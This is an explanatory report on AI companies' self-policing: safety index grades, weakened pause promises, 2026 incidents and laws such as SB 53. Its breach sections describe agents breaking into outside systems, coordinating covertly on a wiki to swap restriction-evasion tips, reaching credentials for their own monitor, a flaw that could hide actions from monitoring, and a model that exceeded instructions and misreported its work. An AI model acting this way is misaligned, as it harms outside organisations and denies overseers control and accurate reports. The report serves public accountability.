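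Companies graded themselves even more generously. Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for finding security flaws, but didn't say that the program covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public releases as sharing information with governments and other companies.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks a broader question in its twice-yearly index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence from before 3 June, and could give each indicator as much weight as they liked. The institute then averaged their grades. These are the overall grades and those for three of the six areas:

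| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D− | F |

Existential safety here means being prepared to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Each company's grade in this area was its lowest or tied for its lowest, and six of the nine companies failed.

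The grades are much harsher than the White House scores because the experts judged whether a company's practices were good enough. OpenAI could keep every promise it has made and still get a C if those promises were too weak.

The grades shouldn't be taken too literally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the experts were already very worried about advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, but a company can have excellent safeguards and still disagree with it. The institute also concedes that it can't verify what companies say about themselves.

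Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers of open models, whose customers can build their own safeguards. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Meta published one while releasing open models.

Seven of the nine companies in the index signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, but Z.ai and Mistral still had not by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and the other three as still implementing theirs. Anthropic's rating relies on the company's own answer to a survey.

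In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks, at a time when 20 had signed the commitments. Researchers at SaferAI, another nonprofit, scored those 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most signatories had therefore published something, as promised, but the frameworks left out much of what a nuclear or aviation safety expert would expect.

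### Late and missing safety reports

In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish safety reports for significant new models. In 2025, three leading developers released models and published the reports late or not at all.

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a report. It said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. A short one appeared about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.
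- OpenAI released its research tool, deep research, in early February and the safety report about three weeks later. In April, it released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, explaining that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.
- xAI said in February that it would revise its draft safety framework within three months, but let the deadline pass without comment. It launched Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. On 20 August, xAI published both a report on Grok 4 and the revised framework.

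OpenAI's explanation is reasonable, since OpenAI already had more capable models than GPT-4.1. Google's is weaker, because it made its "experimental" model free to the public within days. Even a delay of a few weeks matters, because outsiders need the report most when people start using the model. If the report reveals a serious problem three weeks later, the developer has already exposed its users to it.

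A company could report promptly and honestly on its models and still mislead the public, because recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behavior. Rost (2026) makes this point in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and argues that disclosure therefore becomes less useful as AI systems become more capable, but he presents this as a hypothesis based on six cases he rated himself.

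Companies have also followed their frameworks when doing so was burdensome. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later. But about a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that the standard no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders.

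### What happened to the promise to pause?

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy instead recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, but doesn't commit Anthropic to adopting them alone.

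Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do useful safety research. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. The argument is plausible, but no more so than in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and was further from having to keep it.

The new policy gives Anthropic more freedom in its decisions, but it also has improvements that make the company more open about them. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and will pay outsiders to review about once a year whether it has followed its main procedures. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead with a model, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve that decision.

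OpenAI gave itself similar freedom in April 2025. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and explain why it believes they are. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

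The condition about overall risk is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a reckless company releases a model that creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year. If four other companies relaxed their safeguards and each added 0.1 percentage points, each could say it had barely changed the danger, but together they would raise it to about 1.4 percent. The next company to consider relaxing its safeguards would compare its own model with this higher risk, so its contribution would look even smaller.

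The institute's experts thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks and that Meta had retreated too. One of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". That probably gives Anthropic too much blame, since OpenAI adopted its clause ten months earlier.

Companies are sometimes right to change a promise. The first frameworks dealt with dangers that nobody had yet seen, and a company that knows it won't stop unless its rivals do is more honest if it says so. But a promise that depends on what rivals do is weakest when competition is most intense, which is when the public most needs it. Revisions also make compliance scores hard to interpret, because a company could score 100 percent by rewriting each difficult promise just before it had to keep it.

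### Is there a race to the top?

The best argument that voluntary promises work anyway is the "race to the top" Amodei describes, in which companies copy each other's responsible practices to win over recruits, customers and the press. They can also adopt competitors' published safety techniques. Amodei thinks people underestimate these effects because they are decentralized and often implicit.

He also concedes that competition can drive a race to the bottom, and that a company has more influence on others when it is in the lead, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has to contribute to the race it wants to slow in order to improve how other companies behave.

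If Amodei is right, good practices should have spread between companies. The index's evidence from June 2026 can be used to check this for the five leading American developers.

| Practice | Who had adopted it | Who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | All five | None |
| Publishing a detailed account of how models should behave | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, xAI, and Meta, which has promised one |
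| Publishing system prompts (a chatbot's standing instructions) | Anthropic, xAI | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Publishing a whistleblower policy | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Committing to regular outside reviews of whether it follows its framework | Anthropic | OpenAI, which requires outside audits only of security, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |

Safety frameworks spread furthest, and the early ones fit Amodei's account well. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, before any government had set a deadline. But Meta and xAI first published theirs in February 2025, the month the Seoul frameworks were due. The Future of Life Institute also links more recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Anthropic's example may well have shown governments what to ask for, as Amodei could reply, but in that case it worked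 partly because governments took it up.

Other practices spread without Anthropic in the lead. OpenAI began publishing reports on how hackers and propagandists misuse its models in February 2024, and Google and Anthropic published similar reports in early 2025. xAI released its system prompts after unauthorized changes to them had caused two scandals, one of them over racially charged statements by its chatbot Grok. Anthropic had been publishing its own prompts since August 2024, but bad publicity seems to be what led xAI to do the same.

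AI companies have mostly copied each other's documents and have been much slower to copy arrangements that would let an outsider contradict them, such as regular reviews of whether they follow their own rules. Few companies could show that they had acted on their commitment to protect model weights, perhaps partly because recruits can't easily tell which company protects them better.

The best of the 12 frameworks SaferAI scored met 35 percent of its criteria. A company that adopted the best practice from every framework would have reached 52 percent without inventing anything, since the companies could read each other's frameworks. No company had started doing the rest of what SaferAI was looking for.

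Companies can copy each other's loopholes too. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to respond to a rival's weaker safeguards, and under Anthropic's framework, the company's willingness to pause now depends on its competitors. One of the institute's experts thought that how strictly all the developers apply their rules now depends on what competitors do. If that is right, one company abandoning its safeguards could allow all the others to weaken theirs.

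## What do the agent breaches and pauses of 2026 show about self-policing?

AI companies stopped expensive work several times in 2026, apparently without being ordered to, even though they had weakened their written promises to pause. They were much worse at noticing problems and telling the people affected. Their agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks, broke into other organizations' computers during training and testing. In several cases, an outsider found the problem or made it public first.

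### Who found the breaches?

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before it became public | Early September, from outside researchers |
| OpenAI's model at Australia's Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | The government on 10 September, the public in late September |
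| Anthropic's models at three organizations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Meta's model at another company | By 5 August | By 5 August | 5 August |
| Google's model at three companies | May | By 18 September | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response hadn't realized that agents were coordinating.

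Within days, the agents had broken into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network three days later. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

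OpenAI then told the public quickly, within a day or so. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its role secret for long.

OpenAI had also run the test without protections that it used elsewhere. Reducing the models' usual refusals made sense, because OpenAI wanted to measure how well they could hack. But monitoring the agents wouldn't have spoiled that measurement, and OpenAI's monitors for reading a model's reasoning did not cover this test. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

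#### Incidents that OpenAI could have kept quiet

The German wiki case better shows what a company does when nobody has accused it of anything. Agents made more than 15,000 edits to this small programming site, turning it into a message board where they swapped tips for evading restrictions. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and outside researchers exposed the episode in September. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that the company's employees had probably learned about the agents and shut them down.

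That evidence is circumstantial, but a Reuters report carried by The Standard also says OpenAI officials had known about the German site for weeks and kept it quiet. Reuters separately found that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 other websites for unsanctioned communication. OpenAI had not disclosed those sites either.

OpenAI reported the Medicare breach itself, but slowly. On 18 June, an unreleased model accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model didn't reach any personal health records. The company found the breach while reviewing old incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address.

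That was 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. The message then took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. The government is responsible for part of that last delay, although OpenAI could have sent the message to a better address.

On 6 October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologized at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, saying, "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said OpenAI had learned that it should warn people even when it has only partial information. He said it would now notify them immediately and was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

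OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the breach, since a company that cared only about avoiding embarrassment could have said nothing. Without OpenAI's email, Australia might not have discovered the breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI's wider review has also found far more unauthorized activity than its first statements suggested. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. By early October, it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for more, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. The two figures measure slightly different things, since unauthorized activity can be much milder than entering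 an account, but anyone who relied on the July statement would still have badly underestimated how often OpenAI's agents acted without authorization.

#### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations, which the company did not name. It disclosed a fourth case on 9 September.

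KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the other companies' disclosures. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company. According to Meta, a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, a security start-up, had let the model reach the internet. On 18 September, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Gemini had guessed passwords in one case and found them in a public repository in the other two.

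Anthropic's search shows why it would be hard to replace a company's own checks with occasional inspections. If each of the three breaches appeared in one of the 141,000 runs, an inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding any of them. Finding such rare breaches reliably requires searching all the runs, and the company already has the records and computing power to do that. A government could order such a search, but the company would probably still have to carry it out.

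Outsiders have the opposite problem, because they can see an attack without knowing who is behind it. On 28 September, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce said it couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. OpenAI's logs could presumably have helped settle whether its agents were responsible.

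### Who decided how to respond?

The companies mostly decided for themselves what to stop, what to publish and what outsiders could examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate its agents' behavior, and they published a 91-page report in August. But OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

Those dates cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed in May and June or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did that week, but depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped them sooner.

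Government officials have some power to find out more. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The FTC and senators conducting an inquiry have also been asking questions. A subpoena can force a company to hand over records, but it can't make the company stop training a model.

No federal agency has a specific power to do that either, but after Anthropic was forced to suspend its models in June, executives had reason to think the government might step in if they did nothing. The pauses that followed were voluntary in the sense that nobody is known to have ordered them. We can't tell how many would have happened if the companies had felt safe from government action.

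### Which pauses were precautions?

Three of the main pauses and delays followed incidents, and three were mostly precautionary.

| What the company stopped | Why | How long | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: part of the training of its latest models | Hugging Face attack, and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | None public |
| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release | Precaution | About three and a half weeks | A White House official said OpenAI had reported its plan |
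| Anthropic: some training and external cyber evaluations | Incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | None public |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model reached the internet in September | 11 days | None public, and outside reviewers had not verified related fixes |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Precaution, after internal tests | Open-ended | None public |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Precaution | At least six weeks, until January | None public |

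After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that this caused great cost and delay. The company's new monitoring will remain an expense after the pause ends. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a run that used to cost $10 million might now cost roughly $12 million.

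OpenAI's delay of Astra is better evidence of caution, since that model had no part in the attack. In a statement on 7 August, quoted on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI volunteered its plan to delay the release. The official's account confirms that OpenAI told the government about a delay, but not what happened inside the company.

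OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had set the standard, run many of the tests and decided that the model passed. It may well have been right, but a company that wanted to release Astra quickly could have gone through the same steps.

Anthropic's summer pause lasted several weeks, according to Nolan (2026). It followed two incidents, one of which occurred during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing some new features. The teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Those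 criteria made it harder to end the effort once press coverage declined, although Anthropic chose them and judged whether its teams had met them.

#### OpenAI's September pause has ended

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and in some cases they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI resumed the training on 1 October and says it fixed these flaws first.

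The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the public learned of the resumed training on 23 October. By then, it had been running for three weeks. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

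OpenAI said its testers had found no way to get online that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a route that takes more effort, and agents had spent days on the Hugging Face attack.

#### The delays that did not follow a breach

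OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September after its researchers raised concerns. The model had gone beyond its instructions and inaccurately reported what it had done, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). This is roughly how self-policing should work. Employees found a problem in a valuable product, and the company held it back before any customer could use it.

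Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest precaution. Amodei wrote that it was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also pointed out that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its closest rival could lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay, and about 12 percent in an 11-day pause like OpenAI's.

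These are upper limits, because companies can do other useful work in the meantime. Anthropic, for instance, could keep improving its existing models, and better preparation might speed up the delayed training run. By delaying, Anthropic also admitted that its security and alignment weren't yet good enough for the model it had planned to start training in November. Outsiders might be troubled that they learned this from an essay by the company's chief executive, but a less careful company might have started on time.

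### What did employees say?

Employees can often see what a company's unreleased models do months before anyone else can, so they are an important check on self-policing. In July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked for government help in controlling the pace of AI. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics accused the signers of regulatory capture, virtue signaling and naivety about China, and asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop on its own.

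The last criticism is fairer to some signers than to others. An ordinary researcher can't order a pause, and quitting may only mean that someone else does the work. But Amodei, who also signed, can order one. His best answer is that stopping alone would let a rival take the lead, but Anthropic's later delay shows that he had more freedom to slow down than that answer suggests.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within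 the next decade.

It speaks well of Anthropic that Hubinger, a senior employee, could say this in public. But the risk he estimates would be an extraordinary one for any company to accept on everyone else's behalf, even if it believes its rivals would do worse. His number is a personal judgment. Other experts think the danger is far lower, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it.

The warnings continued into late November. Common Dreams (2026) reported that employees feared their companies' newest models were becoming too powerful to control and learning to trick their human overseers. If they are right, releasing the strongest internal models may already be unsafe. The article doesn't name the employees or describe the models' behavior, so readers can't judge whether the employees had seen something alarming or were extrapolating. A company's managers could find out, and OpenAI's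 decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that managers sometimes act on such concerns.

### Restraint, or damage control?

The companies' defenders can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic gave up training time, delayed products and reassigned staff, though no law required it. The two companies also disclosed breaches that the victims might never have traced to them. A regulator would have needed time to understand what had happened at Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI began stopping the relevant tests the day its security team noticed the activity.

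Critics can reply that the companies usually paused after the harm was done, and that the people harmed had never agreed to take part in the tests. Hugging Face had to discover and stop an attack by another company's agents. Moderators of the German wiki had to clean up pages they hadn't asked for, and Australians learned about June's breach in September.

Both accounts are true, but the companies' behavior depended partly on who was at risk. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the company's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that was supposed to detect them. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to stop training even if it cared nothing about Hugging Face. It was slower to disclose incidents that harmed only outsiders, such as those involving Medicare and the German wiki. Google didn't disclose its breaches until four months after they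 happened.

This pattern rests on a handful of cases and has other explanations. The Medicare and wiki incidents were less serious than the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI may have given them lower priority. Anthropic's behavior also fits the pattern less well. It disclosed harm to three other organizations after its own search, and it delayed its next model without an incident forcing it to.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only breaches that somebody found and made public. Anthropic got bad press partly because it reviewed 141,000 test runs. A developer that reviewed none would have had nothing to disclose and might have looked safer. As long as companies can choose whether to search their own records, the number of breaches they report is a poor guide to which of them is most careful.

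## What does binding law add to the White House Accord?

Unlike the White House Accord, a binding law can force AI companies to tell outsiders about dangers, punish those that stay silent, and cover companies that never signed anything. But existing AI laws do less than one might hope. California's SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, and no regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of the new AI safety laws.

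### What the companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. Trump signed it on 29 September with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Hindustan Times reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" to which they agreed:

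- Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team. It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator. It independently assesses whether the controls work.
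- A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure the company acts on them.

All of these reports stay inside the company. If a developer found that its agents had broken into a hospital's network, it could inform its directors, fix the flaw and keep every promise in the accord without telling the hospital. The Biden commitments of 2023 included some public reporting, but no board committee.

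The accord sets no penalties or deadlines and names no one to check whether companies comply. It also leaves important words undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could both fulfill the promise of an independent assessment with very different levels of rigor. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but she is right that the accord's wording allows this.

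Some signatories had little to change. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, and many developers already have internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. xAI, which got an F in the July AI Safety Index, may need to change more.

The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That is much weaker than asking Congress to act, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had done earlier that month.

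The accord could still gain some legal force without Congress. It describes the four layers as something "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should have, so customers might write them into contracts and insurers might ask about them. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), courts might also treat them as part of reasonable care, even for companies that didn't sign. A victim could then argue that a developer without an outside auditor had been negligent.

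Following the industry's custom wouldn't necessarily protect a company, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court said a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### Trump's case for self-policing

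Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He has argued that the United States shouldn't stifle a technology on which it competes with China, and that "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Business Standard). Vice President JD Vance also spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

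There is a decent argument for relying on a voluntary accord. Trump got the leaders of rival companies to accept outside audits in a single day, while Congress had been debating similar requirements for months. The companies can improve the measures without waiting for lawmakers to amend a statute. They also have some reason to keep their word, since another summer of breaches would hurt their sales and make strict regulation more likely.

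But the agreement came quickly partly because it required so little. No company had to accept a particular auditor, publish a report or delay a model. The companies could show they had kept about half of the Biden commitments, which suggests that a moral obligation isn't enough for promises that are hard to keep.

The people involved also disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

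### What the government did next

On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other three officials in charge are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

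Clayton soon sounded less relaxed than the president. On 17 October, he said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He said the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting and that a company is responsible if its product hacks someone's website. His example was Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August.

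Within three weeks of the signing, the official in charge of AI policy was considering a legal duty that the accord had left out. Clayton's force can recommend such a duty, but Congress would probably have to create it.

In November, the Justice Department started its own Super Intelligence Task Force to stop foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters from manipulating American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. Such manipulation is a different problem from a developer losing control of its own models.

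The companies' promised joint standards were slower to appear. In early November, Arnold & Porter still listed them among the things to watch for.

### When a broken promise is illegal

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still get into legal trouble. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and could affect their decisions. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor checks its models but had never hired one, the FTC could bring a case without any AI law.

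The agency has done this with privacy promises. In 2011, it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled without paying a fine, but accepted an order requiring a privacy program and regular outside assessments for 20 years. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

Facebook's case also shows the main weakness of this remedy. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It has to get an order and then wait for the company to violate it, which took about seven years with Facebook. A 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, took away the agency's main tool for making companies repay their customers.

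Most of the accord is too vague to support a strong deception case. It is much harder to prove that a company's controls aren't "robust" than to prove that it has no auditor. Deception law also wouldn't punish a company that openly left the accord and announced that it was taking no precautions.

The remedy also depends on who runs the FTC. In December 2025, the agency under Ferguson set aside its year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it thought the order burdened innovation. Ferguson now has to investigate AI companies while helping to lead the force that coordinates the administration's AI policy.

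He does seem willing to investigate. On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. These inquiries can reveal documents that the accord lets companies keep private, but neither had led to a public penalty by early December.

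Others besides the FTC could enforce these promises. Many states have similar consumer protection laws, some of which allow private lawsuits. Arnold & Porter adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act against a public company if its broken promise amounted to a material misstatement to investors. Anthropic is now a public company, so this could apply to it.

### How the accord compares with four laws

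California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require something that the accord doesn't.

| | Who must comply | What they must disclose | Who audits | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Nothing outside the company | An auditor the company chooses | None | Signed September 2026, no deadlines |
| California's SB 53 | Developers using over 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | No audit required | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
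| New York's RAISE Act | Similar large developers | Safety framework, serious incidents | No audit required, but a new state office oversees developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Safety plans, serious incidents | Safety audits required | Civil penalties | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents for regulators, a public summary of training data, serious incidents | No regular audit, but the EU's AI Office can test models | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

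SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, and the state can fine a developer for not following its framework or for lying about whether it does. This makes a company's own policy enforceable in court. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It is still fairly light regulation, because it doesn't set how safe models have to be.

The EU goes further and requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its developer to withdraw it from the European market.

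### Have these laws worked any better?

It is too early to say much. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the Commission has been able to fine developers only since August. California has the longest record, at less than a year.

In the best-known complaint under SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework called for those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general has not announced a case.

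This dispute would have had no legal consequences under a purely voluntary policy. But it shows how hard it is to enforce a rule the company wrote itself. If its framework is ambiguous, the company can choose the reading that suits it, and the state has to prove that reading wrong.

#### Would the laws have covered the breaches of 2026?

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term mostly covers incidents that killed or injured somebody, or that caused a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the attack didn't meet the definition.

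The Medicare breach was even less likely to qualify, since the agent reached only statistics. If the 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August, counting from the latest date it could have learned of it. It told the Australian government on 10 September. Under SB 53, however, the report would have gone to California, and Australia might not have heard about it.

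European rules come closer. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model. But it isn't clear how far that applies to an unreleased model in an internal test. These laws were mostly designed for catastrophes, so a breach that harms a single company or website can easily fall below their thresholds.

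#### Are the penalties large enough?

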